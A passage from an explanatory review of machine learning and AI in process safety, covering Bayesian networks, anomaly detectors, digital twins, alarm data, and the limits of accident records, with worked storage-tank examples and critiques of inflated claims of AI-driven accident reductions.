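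The software starts with the industry's leak rate for each type of part. When staff repair a part, the software uses the repair record to update the rate for that type. It then forecasts the probability of a leak by any future date and shows which parts contribute most. A planner can move a maintenance job by three months and see how the forecast changes.

The databases need a lot of preparation first. They often leave out pipe flanges, which matter in leak calculations, and their equipment lists often do not match those in the risk assessment. The forecast also resets a part's probability of failure to zero after a planned maintenance job, which is reasonable if the job would reveal a hidden fault or replace a worn part. But Stanley initially assumes a constant leak rate, under which a part that has lasted five years is no more likely to leak next year than a new one. The forecast would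 fall after the job even if the job had made no difference. Stanley described the use of the method as still pending in July 2026 and gave no results from the field.

### Bayesian networks and live protection layers

A Bayesian network can account for the dependence that defeated the protection layers at Buncefield, which updating a single rate does not. The network is a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain, such as whether the gauge is stuck, and each arrow shows a direct influence. Each point has a table giving the probabilities of its states for every combination of states of the points that influence it. When someone enters an observation at any point, software uses Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities at all the others.

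In the tank's network, arrows run from the gauge to both the level control and the alarm. Suppose that a stuck gauge, which also silences the alarm, causes half of the level control's failures. The operator always fails to act in those cases and fails 1 time in 10 in the others, which averages to 55%. The tank then overfills 5.5 times in 10,000 years, whereas an analyst who treats the alarm as independent would calculate one overfill in that period.

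Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from effects. If the level control has failed and the operator has not responded, the probability that the gauge is stuck rises from 50% to 91%.

The network also uses the live status of a protection layer as an observation. If maintenance staff have bypassed the trip, its probability of failure becomes 1, and the overfill frequency is 5.5 in 100 a year while the bypass lasts. Just after a successful test, the trip's probability of failure is close to zero, and it rises to about 2 in 100 by the next annual test. An ordinary assessment uses the average of 1 in 100 throughout. But the network can only use what the plant records, so it would have treated Buncefield's trip as working despite the missing padlock.

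*An Approach to Update the Failure Rates of Safety Barriers* (Lee, Khakzad and colleagues, 2022) combines the two methods by updating the failure rates inside a network as operating experience accumulates. Its example is a pressure vessel holding a toxic substance at an ammonia plant. *Dynamic Risk Assessment of Furnace System Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Chati, Zerrouki and colleagues, 2026) repeats the network at successive times, so that a component's condition today affects its probable condition tomorrow.

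### Turning an anomaly score into a probability

Some equipment does not report its own condition, and a stuck gauge still gives a reading. An anomaly detector checks for such faults by learning the pattern of normal operation and measuring how far new readings depart from it.

If petrol flows at 600 cubic metres an hour into a tank with a floor area of 500 square metres, the level should rise by 20 centimetres every ten minutes. Engineers fit a model to records of fillings they believe were fault-free, so that it predicts the rise from the flow meter and valve positions. With hundreds of instruments, they might use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses all the readings into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the readings from those numbers. It rebuilds unfamiliar patterns less accurately than familiar ones, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score.

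If the tank model's predictions are normally within about 2 centimetres, a stuck gauge produces an error ten times as large. The engineers must choose how large an error triggers an alarm. Even if the error exceeds that threshold in only 1 in 1,000 normal ten-minute periods, a tank that fills around the clock will have a false alarm about once a week. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but can miss a gauge that sticks briefly.

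An anomaly score measures how far the readings differ from the training data, so a score of ten does not mean that an overfill is ten times more likely. A new pump could raise the score in a safe plant, and a seized trip valve may not affect the readings until it has to operate. To estimate the probability of a fault from the score, engineers need to know how often the detector flags real faults, how often it flags healthy equipment and how common the fault is.

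A worn gauge might stick in 1 filling out of 100, and a detector might catch 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 5% of healthy fillings. Among 10,000 fillings, it would flag 80 with a stuck gauge and 495 without, so a flagged filling would have a 14% chance of a stuck gauge. If a stuck gauge defeats the level control and the alarm, leaving only the trip, the chance of an overfill during a flagged filling is 1.4 in 1,000, compared with about 2 in 100,000 without a flag. The flag therefore gives an operator good reason to stop the pump and measure the level by hand. This is probably the best argument for live risk figures, because an annual average could not prompt that decision. However, estimating the 80% requires enough known faults, and most plants have few.

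A detector may also be wrong because conditions have changed since its training. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) proposes a monitor that compares the distribution of incoming data with that of the training data, expresses the similarity as a level of confidence in the learned model, and passes this to a Bayesian network. The network recalculates the risk, and the result feeds into the next cycle. Engineers must still compare the confidence levels with the model's actual error rates to find out whether these levels are calibrated, meaning that outputs with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

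### Digital twins for process safety

A digital twin is a software model kept up to date with data from the real system it represents. *Architecture for Dynamic Process Safety Management Using Digital Twin and Machine Learning* (Aljahwari and Prabhu, 2026) combines most of the elements described above in one design for oil and gas plants. Sensor readings go to a trained Bayesian network, which estimates the probabilities of excess pressure, a leak and further consequences. These probabilities feed a bow-tie that changes as the protection layers weaken. A dashboard shows staff the bow-tie, the condition of each layer and recommended actions.

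Aljahwari and Prabhu built a prototype for a pressure relief valve and simulated the valve's deterioration. They generated the training data with a computer program, so the network learned relationships they had already written down. The prototype shows that its parts work together, but it cannot show that the probabilities are right for a real valve.

*Demonstrator*, from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, shows the calculation inside such a twin more clearly. A compressor pushes gas into an export pipeline that is too weak for the compressor's full pressure. If the line is blocked, the process control system should act at 210 bar, and a separate protection system at 230 bar. DNV puts the pipe's strength at 239 bar, with a standard deviation of 10 bar.

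The digital twin takes in the compressor's power and outlet pressure, and a fast machine-learning model, used in place of the flow simulation, estimates the pressure in the line. A Bayesian network combines this estimate with the pipe's strength and the condition of the two protection layers to give the probability of a burst if the line is blocked. The probability falls after each successful test of the protection system, and is zero when the compressor isn't running hard enough to burst the pipe.

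In DNV's example, which again uses synthetic data, if the pipe's strength is normally distributed, there is an 18% chance that it is below 230 bar. So if the control system fails, the pipe could burst before the second system is due to act. A table of working and failed layers would not show this risk. An operator can reduce it by running the compressor at lower power, without improving either layer.

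*The BowTie as a Digital Twin* (2024), by researchers at the University of Huddersfield and the chemical company Syngenta, uses data from a working plant. It matches each protection layer on a batch reactor to the instruments that would show it operating. One layer, for example, should shut off steam to the reactor when the temperature passes 115 °C. The data showed that this layer was needed five times in 2023 and worked each time.

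Matching each protection layer to an instrument was useful before any data arrived. The original bow-tie listed a bursting disc as a protection layer, but experienced operators explained that it was there to protect the relief valve from corrosion. Another layer depended on sampling that the plant no longer did. The team also found no automatic block to stop the operator adding more catalyst after an oversized dose. An ordinary review could have found all of this, but having to name an instrument for every layer made the gaps hard to overlook.

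The Syngenta twin produces counts, however, and five successes are weak evidence that a layer fails only 1 time in 100. A layer that failed 1 time in 10 would still have a 59% chance of working all five times. The researchers also suggest that relying on continuously monitored control systems may be safer than installing independent layers that rarely operate, though they admit this is controversial. Buncefield is a strong argument against it, because the gauge that operators were monitoring stuck.

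Digital twins can also estimate quantities that are hard to measure. *Use of digital twins for process safety management* describes a learned model that estimates the stress in small pipe connections on an offshore platform from pressure and flow, because the platform has too many connections to fit a sensor to each. A Bayesian network then estimates how long each connection will last before it fails from fatigue cracking. But *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* describes most such systems as concepts, prototypes or limited pilots, with little evidence of long-term use in industry.

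### Learning from alarms

Alarms are a promising source of data because plants have so many. In *Development of Data-Driven Methods for Dynamic Risk Management in the Chemical Industry*, Tamascelli (2024) trained models on alarm records to predict, among other things, chatter, in which an alarm switches on and off repeatedly. If the tank's high-level alarm does this all week, the operator may well ignore it when the level really is high, and the assumed 1 in 10 chance of a missed alarm is then too low. With some warning, maintenance staff could fix the cause first.

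Another purpose was to recognise alarm floods, when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Tamascelli used a technique from language processing, treating each flood as a sentence and each alarm as a word. The model represents each alarm as a short list of numbers and adjusts them to predict which other alarms are likely to occur near it. Alarms that occur near the same other alarms end up with similar numbers. A program can then compare a developing flood with past ones and suggest what kind of upset is under way. Tamascelli tested the thesis's methods on real cases, but predicting an alarm is a different task from estimating the probability of an accident.

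Near misses can provide that link. *Process Safety and AI* (2021), a talk at a meeting of American chemical engineers, reviewed ways of combining alarm data with Bayesian statistics, since serious accidents are too rare to supply the data. Each alarm counts as a success for a protection layer if the operator deals with it there, and as a failure if it escalates to the next layer.

For the tank, suppose the prior carries the same weight as having seen operators miss one alarm in ten. If they then miss 2 of the next 40, the estimate becomes 3 in 50, or 6%, and the fire frequency falls from 3 to about 2 in 100,000 a year. This method quickly replaces a borrowed number with a local one, but it assumes that people who respond well to routine alarms will respond equally well at 3 a.m. during a flood.

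### Where the improvement figures come from

Reviews of this field often quote large gains. *Artificial intelligence in process safety* (Selvam, Raja and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements of 30% to 60% over traditional methods in detecting anomalies and classifying near misses, not in preventing accidents. The abstract does not name a study, a measure or a baseline, so it is unclear from the abstract what these figures mean. An improvement of 30% could mean, for example, that a detector catches 65% of faults where an older one caught 50%.

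*Artificial intelligence in process safety and risk management* (Ziani, Hassall and colleagues) makes stronger claims. In a passage about AI and HAZOP, it links better diagnostic accuracy to a 25% fall in incidents, citing *The potential of artificial intelligence to improve patient safety* (Bates, Levine and colleagues, 2021). That paper reviews how AI might reduce harm in healthcare from problems such as infections, drug reactions and falls, so any reduction it reports would be in harm to patients.

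Ziani and colleagues also report that digital twins reduced safety incidents by 30% in subway tunnel excavation. In their conclusion, they leave out the tunnels and write that digital twins "reduced safety accidents by 30%". Their source is *A Review Of Intelligent Subway Tunnels Based On Digital Twin Technology* (Zhao, Liu and Mu, 2024), which describes research on the subject as "still in its infancy". That is hard to reconcile with a well-measured fall in accidents. No before-and-after count of accidents at a process plant has been found to support either figure.

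Judging by their titles, the sources for two more of the chapter's claims seem unlikely to support them. The chapter attributes a fall of up to 50% in accident rates to AI-driven STPA and fault detection, citing an article on the need for system-theoretic hazard analysis. It also attributes a 30% fall in industrial accidents to predictive maintenance, citing an article on rapid manufacturing for emergencies.

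People in the industry seem to have noticed the gap. IT Brief UK's *AI adoption in process safety rising but impact on incidents lags* (2025) reports a survey of 300 senior safety professionals by Sphera, a software vendor that may have had a commercial interest in a more favourable result. A good start would be for companies to measure the reduction in risk as they introduce such systems, as *Process safety in the era of AI* (Selvam, Raja and colleagues, 2026) proposes.

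A lower risk estimate does not make a plant safer, and supporters of continuous updating would need to be careful not to count it as a safety improvement. Ziani and colleagues describe a study of a crude oil tank in which a bow-tie and a Bayesian network gave a probability of severe accidents 10 to 1,000 times lower than a traditional assessment. They present this as AI lowering the probability of an accident, but the two methods had produced different estimates for the same tank.

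## The view that models may assist but people must make the risk judgement

Some risk researchers and process safety engineers hold that people must decide whether to believe a risk estimate, whether it comes from a language model's draft or a live calculation. They accept the use of a model to suggest a cause during a HAZOP, tidy up notes or flag an odd reading. They object when a company treats the model's list of hazards as complete, or its frequency estimate as the whole of the risk. Sutton, an engineer who uses language models for research, describes them in *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety* as helpful but not authoritative. In *Artificial intelligence for risk analysis*, Stødle, Flage and colleagues (2024) see uses for AI in describing consequences and uncertainty and in managing knowledge, but conclude that risk analysis cannot be fully automated.

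There are four main arguments for this view. For each, it matters whether human teams have the same weakness as models, because a shared weakness is not a reason to prefer people.

### The knowledge behind a number

1. Risk includes what people do not know about a plant, as well as how often things have gone wrong.
2. A frequency fitted to past data reflects only what the records contain and what the modeller assumed.
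3. So the frequency leaves out part of the risk, and someone must judge how much that part matters.

The first premise comes from Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger. Aven (2010) defines risk as (A, C, U), where A is events, C is their consequences, and U is the uncertainty about both. An analyst describes risk as (A, C, P, U, K), where P is a probability that expresses the analyst's degree of belief and K is the background knowledge behind it, including assumptions. In his slides on food safety, *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven calls food safe only if the probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge supporting that probability is strong enough.

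Suppose two storage tanks each have an estimated overfill frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. At one, engineers have traced the cables and confirmed that the alarm has its own sensor. At the other, someone assumed so from a diagram. The two tanks have the same probability (P), but the background knowledge (K) supporting it is much weaker for the second.

A statistician might reply that the estimated frequency can include the doubt. If there is a 10% chance that the second tank's alarm shares the gauge, which would make an overfill ten times as likely, the combined frequency is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 in 10,000 a year. This works for any doubt that somebody has thought of. But *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* points out that background knowledge can hide uncertainties, and the calculation leaves those out. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014)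 also question whether probabilities can properly reflect what people know about rare catastrophes, and discuss alternatives such as giving a range of probabilities.

Human analysts have the same problem. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report what happened when seven European teams analysed the same ammonia store. The teams worked from the same plant documents and had a site visit and a long question session. Six of them calculated frequencies, which at first differed by up to four orders of magnitude. The organisers then fixed details such as pipe lengths and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated:

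| Accident | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed pipe breaks | 1.8 in 10 million | 4.6 in a million | 26 |
| A pressurised tank ruptures | 4 in 10 million | 1.3 in 100,000 | 33 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.3 in 100,000 | 8 in 1,000 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 in 10 million | 2.1 in 1,000 | 14,000 |

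The last row shows why K matters. One team split the truck accident into four causes, including the truck moving while connected, and found published data for only one. It guessed the values for the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Without that team's estimate, the ratio falls to 40. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic. But some of the lower estimates may omit causes for which there were no data, and a machine learning model fitted to the published records would omit those causes too.

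The teams agreed much better on the order of the risks. Nearly all of the six teams picked the same accidents as most likely, and all six agreed on the least likely. Their results are therefore better evidence for which hazard to tackle first than for whether a plant meets a numerical target. Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier European exercise in which individual teams' error ranges were much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

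Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, conclude from several such exercises that quantitative risk assessment is not accurate enough to support comparisons with fixed targets. They reason that a method cannot be accurate if competent people using it get very different answers. A learned model could give everyone the same answer and so pass this test, but still be wrong.

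Aven's argument is therefore a good reason to state the assumptions behind every risk figure, whether a person or a model produces it. It supports leaving the judgement to people only where they can get information the model lacks, for instance by walking to the tank and tracing the cable.

### A hazard list that nobody can check

1. A hazard study helps only with the hazards that it identifies.
2. Before an accident, no one can verify that the list is complete.
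3. So a company should not accept a model's list as finished, and people must keep looking.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, note that accidents may not have revealed every hazard even by the time a system is scrapped. There is therefore no complete list of hazards to check an assessment against.

It is possible to estimate what is missing, using a method that biologists use to count animals. They tag some animals, release them and see how many of the next catch have tags. If two teams work independently, find N₁ and N₂ hazards and have N₁₂ in common, the estimated total is:

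N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

Caseley and colleagues tried this on two contractors competing to supply the same British military equipment. The contractors spent 344 and 350 hours on the early safety work, and both used HAZOP and checklists. Halfway through, one had found 45 hazards and the other 33, with only 22 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 67.5, and the two lists together contained 56, so both teams had probably missed about 11. By the end they had 40 and 41 hazards with 35 in common, and the estimated number missing had fallen to about one.

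That last estimate is probably too low. The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, their lists will overlap heavily and look almost complete. The same would apply if a company compared its team's list with a language model's. Both lists may draw on the same famous accidents, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that nothing is missing.

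The contractors also disagreed about severity. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but in two cases one contractor rated the hazard "negligible" and the other rated it "catastrophic". Some of the differences arose because one of the two designs used more toxic materials.

Results also differ between hazard studies of chemical plants. Schmidt and Herbig (2019) reject the common belief that different HAZOP teams will get the same results for the same process. *PHAs at Identical Plants* compares their studies of two processes, each run at several sites, and reports that hazards recognised at only one site were as common as hazards recognised at every site. Real differences between the sites may explain part of this. Caseley and colleagues also describe older experiments by Suokas, in which HAZOP found 71% of the hazards in accident reports. In one of Suokas's cases, the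 most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

Incomplete lists are therefore not unique to models. The ammonia teams all found the most important events, but Lauridsen and colleagues warn against applying that result to accident prevention. The methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and the measures that would prevent them.

The argument is stronger when it concerns many plants at once. Human teams miss different things, so a company with five similar sites can compare five studies and learn from the differences. If all five studies start from the same model's draft, they may all miss the same hazard, and comparing them would not reveal it. However, a model could also alert the other four sites to a hazard found at one. *Risk science applied to major risk events in history* (Thekdi and Aven, 2023) suggests that many disasters called unforeseeable could have been foreseen.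 Where the knowledge already existed, a good search tool could help a team find it.

### What a team learns from doing the study

1. Safe operation depends on people who understand how their plant can fail.
2. They gain some of that understanding by working out causes and consequences together.
3. Correcting a finished draft involves less of this work.
4. So a company that replaces the workshop with a draft loses understanding, even if the worksheet is just as good.

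Schmidt and Herbig value a HAZOP for the discipline it imposes on the team and for its record of the team's subjective judgements. George Apostolakis, a defender of quantitative risk assessment, makes a similar case for numerical studies. As Rae and colleagues explain, he argues that doing the analysis helps people to set priorities, communicate across disciplines and see where they need more information, but he does not defend the total risk figure. A company that buys only the finished figure misses the benefits of doing the analysis.

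The Syngenta team, for instance, learned the real purpose of its bursting disc by asking experienced operators. A draft that listed the disc as a protection layer would have looked reasonable.

However, only the people who take part in the workshop get this benefit. Other operators may never see the study, and some have no access to it. Participants probably learn less in the last week of a workshop that runs for weeks than in the first. Rae and colleagues also point out that no one has tested practitioners' belief in the value of the exercise against a control group. Researchers could do so by asking two groups of operators to diagnose simulated faults, after one group had built a hazard study and the other had corrected a draft.

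The argument also applies to only some uses of language models. A tool that turns the meeting's transcript into a worksheet leaves the discussion intact, and one that supplies questions could improve it. The loss is likely to be greatest for junior staff. Frank, in *AI and Process Safety*, hoped that AI might make up for experienced engineers retiring, but found enough errors in its answers to advise caution, especially for less experienced people. They have the most to gain from help and are the least able to recognise a bad answer. Frank's examples date from 2024, and newer models may well avoid those particular errors.

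### Who answers for the judgement

1. When a company decides that a plant is safe enough to run, someone must be able to explain and answer for that decision.
2. A model cannot be held responsible.
3. A person can properly answer only for a judgement that they understand well enough to defend.
4. So a person must make the judgement, with the model's output as one input.

Sutton proposes that engineers test an AI-generated analysis by asking whether they would sign it if they knew that an experienced investigator, a regulator or an opposing expert would review it after an accident. If they would not, the analysis may still be useful, but Sutton does not count it as professional work.

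People and models differ in accountability, though both can produce incomplete hazard lists. An engineer who could lose a job or a licence has a reason to check the work. At Flixborough, requiring a named engineer to defend the calculation for the temporary pipe might have revealed that nobody had done one.

But someone can be answerable for a judgement and still be wrong, and the third premise proves less than it seems to. Engineers already sign for the results of gas dispersion programs whose calculations they could not repeat by hand, relying on evidence that the program works for that kind of release. They could rely on a learned model in the same way if the evidence were good enough. The argument is therefore a reason to require proof that the model is reliable, but it does not rule out relying on the model. The signature also gives little assurance if the engineer tends to accept whatever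 the model produces.

The people who design and configure a model may already have made part of the risk judgement. Le Coze and Antonsen, in *Safety in the Digital Age*, ask what happens to decision-making authority when companies program decisions in advance. Whoever sets the alarm threshold on the tank's anomaly detector decides how many stuck gauges it will miss, perhaps years before an operator sees the result. Havtil, Norway's offshore regulator, reports worrying cases in *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* in which the specialists who developed such systems knew too little about major accidents.

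### Intelligence augmentation

A moderate version of this view is called intelligence augmentation. Faisal Khan and Stratos Pistikopoulos of Texas A&M University developed it with colleagues as a framework for combining models with human decisions in running a plant. AIChE's *Enhancing Process Safety in Industry 4.0* (2024) reports that they avoid relying on AI alone because it is opaque, adapts poorly and is sensitive to disturbances. The last row below shows the tasks they would give to models, as listed in Texas A&M University's *Artificial + human intelligence merge in the world of process safety systems*. The other rows are Sutton's examples.

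| The model's task | What people still do |
|---|---|
| Suggest a cause that the HAZOP team overlooked | The team checks whether the cause is real |
| Turn scattered notes about starting a reactor into a procedure | Operations managers approve it and train staff |
| Prepare slides about an incident | The presenter makes sure of being able to answer hard questions |
| Analyse live data, detect faults and predict maintenance needs | People make the decisions, weighing wider considerations, including ethical and social ones |

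People who hold this view accept much of the case for continuous monitoring. Some developers recommend a similar division of work. Jamieson, whose company built HAZOP.AI, thinks a language model is more reliable when it interprets a request and retrieves the answer from a database than when it has to work out the whole answer itself.

Khan and colleagues expect augmentation to reduce incidents, but the university's account gives no measurements. It lists risks from human involvement, including biased judgement, mistaken feedback to the model and conflict between the person and the model. The University at Buffalo's talk announcement, *Faisal Khan*, describes such conflict as a possible and as yet unexplored cause of accidents.

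Keeping a person in charge does not settle whether it is safer to let the operator overrule the tank's detector or to let the detector stop the pump by itself. Suppose the detector flags a stuck gauge while the operator believes that the pump has slowed down. If the operator can overrule the detector, the warning helps only when the operator believes it. A detector that can stop the pump by itself has become part of the plant's controls.

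### Where the three views disagree

Supporters of all three views could accept a language model that suggests extra hazards to a full HAZOP team. They part over what happens when a company relies on a model more heavily, and their positions lead to different predictions on five questions:

| Question | Language models should draft studies | Risk figures should update continuously | People must make the judgement |
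|---|---|---|---|
| Do records contain enough to estimate the risk of a major accident? | Drafting needs past accident reports more than failure rates | Yes, if alarms and near misses count as data | No, they mostly describe routine failures |
| Do language models find the hazards that matter? | Yes, including some that teams miss | Live figures still depend on someone having found the hazard | They find familiar hazards and miss those specific to the plant |
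| Do models stay accurate when the plant changes? | A new draft can follow each change to the diagrams | Yes, or a monitor will give warning | No, and the error may go unnoticed |
| Do analysts do better with a model's output? | Yes, they spend the time saved on doubtful rows | Yes, they act sooner on a deteriorating layer | They search less and miss what the model missed |
| What would justify relying on a model? | Good results against expert studies | Probabilities that match what later happens | Strong evidence, and a person able to defend each judgement |

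## Whether accident and failure records contain enough to learn from

The earlier calculation estimated that the storage tank overflows once in 10,000 years. A model can learn that figure directly only from records of overflows, and most tanks have never overflowed. Supporters of continuously updated risk figures reply that plants produce plenty of other data, such as alarms, test results and near misses. Whether those data are enough depends partly on how many events there are and what people record about them.

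### How much an accident-free history proves

Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of having none in N plant-years is e^(−λN). The 95% upper bound is the rate that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

After 30 years without an overfill, the owner of one tank can rule out only rates above about 1 in 10 a year, which is how often the level control alone fails. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 a year takes about 30,000 tank-years without an overfill, or 1,000 tanks for 30 years. If one overfill occurred in that time, the bound would rise to 4.7/N, where N is the number of tank-years, and the company would need about 47,000 tank-years. Before the *Reactor Safety Study*, reactors had run for 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which was enough to rule out only rates above about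 1 in 67 a year.

The true rate may be far below the bound. Bayesian updating gives a lower figure if the analyst starts from a low prior, but that figure then depends mostly on the prior.

Test records for protection layers have the same weakness. The tank's trip should fail 1 time in 100. If it failed 1 time in 10 instead, it would still pass all of ten tests 35% of the time. A trip that met the target would pass all ten about 90% of the time, so ten passes are only 2.6 times as likely with the better trip. It takes about 300 passes in a row to support a failure probability of 1 in 100. Annual tests would take 300 years to produce that record for one trip, or three years for 100 identical trips.

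Fault trees and event trees help because they break a rare accident into events that are common enough to count. Among 1,000 tanks, level controls would fail about 100 times a year, and operators would fail to deal with about 10 of those failures. Confirming that the layers fail independently is harder. To show from records that the trip still fails only 1 time in 100 when the other layers have already failed, the company would need about 300 such cases. At 10 a year, collecting them would take 30 years, or the same 30,000 tank-years as before.

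Strong dependence shows up much sooner. If the alarm and the control system use the same gauge, as in the Bayesian network example, operators will miss about 55 failures in 100 instead of 10. One year of records from 1,000 tanks would be enough to detect this, if staff recorded both the control failure and the lack of response. An engineer could also find the shared gauge in an afternoon by tracing the cables.

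### Alarms that are nearly always false

Rarity also limits models that watch for precursors. Suppose 1 hour in 10,000 precedes an accident, and a detector flags 95% of those hours and 1% of all others. This is what happens in a million hours:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours that precede an accident | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 other hours | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, or about 1 in 106. Staff would get a false alarm roughly every four days and a true one about every 14 months. These figures assume nearly one accident a year. For a tank that overflows once in 10,000 years, only about 1 in 900,000 of the same detector's flags would be right.

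For half its alarms to be correct in the first case, the detector would have to flag only about 1 normal hour in 10,500. Plants have enough normal data to measure a false-alarm rate that low, but too few accidents to measure the 95% sensitivity. A detector that caught all ten known accidents could still have a true sensitivity of only 74%.

Common events are more practical to predict. If a gauge sticks in 1 filling out of 100, a detector's warnings are far more likely to be right than they would be for a much rarer fault. Tamascelli trained a model on real industrial alarm records to predict whether a critical alarm would follow within 30 minutes of an operator acknowledging a minor one. The model caught 90% of the cases where one did, and 34% of its warnings were right. That rate is tolerable if a false warning only makes the operator take a second look.

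### What people leave out of the records

Selvam and colleagues list sparse and biased incident data among the continuing problems of AI in process safety. Collecting more records would solve the sparseness but leave several of the biases in place.

Many failures never reach a database. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) uses regulator-reviewed event reports from Chinese nuclear stations. According to the paper, these reports may under-represent near misses and brief confusion that operators resolve before anything becomes reportable. If the tank's staff report only a third of level control failures, the recorded rate will be about 0.03 a year instead of 0.1, and the calculated fire frequency will be a third of what it should be.

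Reporting also varies between sites. *An overview of Accidents, Near Misses and Anomalies* (Pirone, Agnello and colleagues, 2026) describes EsOpIA, an archive of reports from Italian major-hazard sites. It cautions that a high number of reports may reflect a stronger safety culture and more care in noticing and recording near misses. A model that treated every report as a sign of danger could therefore rank the most careful sites as the riskiest.

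Causes are often missing or oversimplified. In *Automatic classification of industrial accident causes using NLP*, García, Fajardo-López and colleagues (2026) used keyword rules to sort 1,234 reports from eMARS, the European Union's database of major accidents, into six causes. The rules matched no cause in 107 reports. Each of the others received only one cause, which loses information because major accidents usually have several. Buncefield, for example, involved both a poorly maintained gauge and a disabled safeguard. When the evidence for two causes is equal, the rules assign maintenance.

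García and colleagues trained two models, the better of which matched the rules' labels on 51% of the reports held back for testing. It is hard to know how much of the error is due to the model. After the researchers relabelled 389 reports more consistently, the weaker model improved from 41% to 54% in cross-validation, which tests a model on each part of the data in turn, but only from 47% to 49% on held-back reports.

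Other labels are people's ratings of themselves. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework*, trained a network to predict nuclear operators' situation awareness, meaning how well they perceive and understand what the plant is doing. The network predicted questionnaire ratings with an average error of 13.8%. But an operator who has misunderstood the plant may feel well informed and give a high rating, which a model would reproduce even if it predicted the ratings perfectly.

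Successful intervention causes a less obvious bias. Over ten years, 1,000 tanks would have about 1,000 level control failures. Operators would catch 900 of them before the tank overflowed, trips would catch another 99, and one tank would overflow. A model fitted only to the outcomes would predict that 999 in 1,000 of these failures are harmless, which is true only while the operators and trips are in place. If the company removed the trips because of this prediction, it would have about 100 overfills in the next ten years.

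The same problem could arise with Tamascelli's alarm model. If no critical alarm follows, the record looks the same whether the original problem was trivial or the operator fixed it. Such records suit the model's purpose, which is to help operators judge whether their response is likely to work, but they would be a poor basis for deciding which alarms to delete. EsOpIA's software offers a partial remedy because it labels actions that stopped an incident from escalating, such as noticing a leak or raising the alarm.

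### A perfect score on 160 deviations

*Machine learning and bayesian network based on fuzzy AHP framework* (2025) shows how much a model's results depend on the labels. The researchers trained several kinds of model on 160 deviations from a HAZOP of a plant with electrolysis cells, and three of the models reached an accuracy of 1.0000.

A model trained on HAZOP worksheets would most likely predict the team's own risk ratings, because a worksheet records what the team thought about each deviation and not whether it later happened. *Safety, health, and environmental risk assessment of the aromatic outlet*, a study of an Iranian petrochemical plant, shows how a team can produce these ratings. It ranked likelihood from 1 to 6 and severity from 1 to 9, then used the two ranks to class each hazard as high, medium or low. A model that receives both ranks can get a perfect score by learning the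 company's table, which has only 54 possible pairs. If it receives the equipment and the type of deviation instead, it may learn which ones the team tends to worry about.

The test may also have been small. If the researchers held back a fifth of the rows, the models were tested on only 32, and getting all 32 right is compatible with a true error rate of up to 9%. Ratings at another plant would also be harder to predict, because rows from one study tend to resemble each other. The same pump, for example, can appear in several rows.

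A model that imitates a team's ratings could still be useful for checking consistency, such as by flagging two similar leaks that the team rated differently. But it cannot show whether the team was right, because it could learn to match either of Caseley and colleagues' two contractors perfectly, even where they disagreed about severity. To learn about the risk itself, it would need a record of which deviations occurred over the following years, and most of the serious ones would not have occurred.

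### Near misses and shared records

The strongest counterargument is that lesser events are plentiful. EsOpIA holds 6,023 reports of operating experience, mostly near misses and anomalies, compared with 4 major accidents. Pirone and colleagues searched the operating reports and found 1,636 that mentioned a loss of containment, 447 a fire and 53 an explosion. Another 242 mentioned corrosion, including 77 about pipelines and 55 about tanks.

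An inspector can use these counts to decide where to look first, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of pipelines and tanks in service and how long each has run. The archive covers 312 of the 505 Italian sites in the highest hazard class, and Pirone and colleagues did not analyse the results statistically.

Nuclear analysts use precursor analysis to estimate probabilities from near misses. They take a real event, mark the parts that failed in the event tree and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. For example, if a tank's gauge sticks, the chance of an overfill might be 1 in 1,000 with an independent alarm and 1 in 100 with an alarm that relies on the same gauge. The near miss shows that the gauge failed, but analysts still need another source for the probability that the alarm fails.

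Those numbers can be imprecise. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) presents models for precursor analysis at nuclear stations. It gives a range of 2 in 100 to 2 in 10 for the chance that operators fail to stop the reactor coolant pumps after a loss of seal cooling. Multiplying two probabilities that each have a tenfold range gives a result with a hundredfold range.

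Companies can also pool their data, which is the only realistic way to reach 300 trip tests in a few years. However, incident databases use different categories and terms, so someone has to translate the records first. A pooled average also hides bad plants. If level controls fail 0.05 times a year at 900 tanks and 0.55 times a year at the other 100, the average is 0.1. An owner who used that average for one of those 100 tanks would underestimate its fire frequency by a factor of more than five. Updating the average with local records would correct some of the error, but only after several failures.

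### Faults made in a simulator

A simulator can produce accidents that no plant has had, and more of them than any company could collect from real plants. *Deep Transformer Networks for Time Series Classification* (2021) uses 10,000 simulated versions of a station blackout, in which a nuclear plant loses its alternating-current power. The researchers varied what happened next, including whether a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape.

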